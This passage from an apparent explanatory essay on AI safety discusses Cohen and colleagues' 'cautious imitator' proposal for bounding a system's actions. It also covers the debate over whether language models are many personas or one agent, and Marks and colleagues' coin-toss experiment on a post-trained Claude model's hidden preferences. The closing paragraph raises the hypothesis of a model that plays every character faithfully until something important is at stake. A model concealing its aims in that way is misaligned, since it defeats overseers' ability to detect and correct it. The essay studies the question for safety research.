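Any policy that stays within a given budget of the cautious imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the keeper. If the keeper would never open the sluice above a crew, the system cannot do so under any finite budget. The twins no longer matter, because a single heavily weighted component rules out an action by giving it zero probability. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

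The guarantee again requires realizability and a low enough threshold. The system must also be able to stop and ask for help, since the components may disagree so much that no action fits the budget. Cohen and colleagues add that keeping a system close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman intelligence achieves. They couldn't test the proposal, because nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator with a practical amount of computing. Training several networks might be a start, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to recommend it without a strong argument that the networks cover all the hypotheses that matter.

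### Where the analogy breaks

The parts of a network read from and write to a shared internal stream at every layer, rather than running side by side from input to output. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a reply to the persona account, compares post-training to a betting market in which money moves between traders who are already rich, but acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete for this reason. The careful and the careless keeper may use the same knowledge of hydraulics and much of the same machinery for planning. Nobody can cleanly remove one character from a network the way we could remove a planner from a mixture and rescale the other weights. Open questions in *the persona selection model* include how far characters share knowledge and inclinations, and what exactly a persona is.

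Training can build new strategies, which reweighting a static mixture cannot do. Networks that started from random parameters have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning, without human games to imitate, so a network can pursue a goal without imitating a character. How much post-training adds to a language model is unclear. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to acquire new chess skills. Comparisons of internal activity before and after post-training have found some new patterns, though in one study these made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

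Training can also destroy hypotheses that a mixture would keep at a low weight. The log-loss bound doesn't cover a network after further training. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* mentions the complaint that models get worse at creative writing during post-training, as if only the Assistant's way of writing had survived.

Some developers aim for a single character. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes character training as changing a model's parameters to give it one stable persona. Long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks may go further. One commenter on the persona account thought this would gradually distort the Assistant until the distinction between the character and the network stopped being useful. Someone replied by comparing the result to a mammal's forelimb, which can become a wing or a flipper and still have recognisable bones. If one such character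 controlled nearly everything a model did, in every context, the model would be like the mixture with 99 per cent of its weight on one planner, and "one agent" would be the better description.

The mixture reading therefore works best within a single conversation with a model that has finished training, because the parameters stay fixed, like the components of a static mixture, and only the text changes.

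### Many characters or one agent

Marks and colleagues report an experiment that begins to separate the two descriptions. They wrote a message from a user who is about to toss a coin. The user will ask a harmless question about dice if it lands heads, and will ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off at "it came up". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, although it was completing the user's sentence and not the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks and sides of the coin, so a bias toward the word "heads" can't explain the result. Before post-training, the model usually gave each side about 50 per cent.

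So post-training left a preference that affects words outside the Assistant's own replies. This could mean the network itself has a preference. It could also mean the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters, or that the network now predicts stories will turn out as the Assistant would like.

A further experiment could vary what the narrator wants, which these 50 combinations didn't do. The narrator tossing the coin could sometimes be a public health inspector and sometimes a poisoner who always seems to get lucky. If the result follows the narrator's wishes, and the model shows no consistent preference across hundreds of such characters, that is evidence for many characters with no common aim. Getting the same result whoever the narrator is would suggest that the characters share something.

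What the characters share might still be only a filter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject when it has to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, and changing the subject doesn't require a plan. To test for an aim, experimenters would have to change which words lead to the outcome, explain the change in the text, and see whether the model switches to the new words in every character's voice. They should also choose an outcome on which the characters disagree, so that they don't mistake a shared intermediate aim, like the planners' full reservoir in winter, for a common goal.

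Finding such an aim would be stronger evidence than failing to find one, because an agent could play every character faithfully until something important was at stake, like the patient planner with its forecasts.
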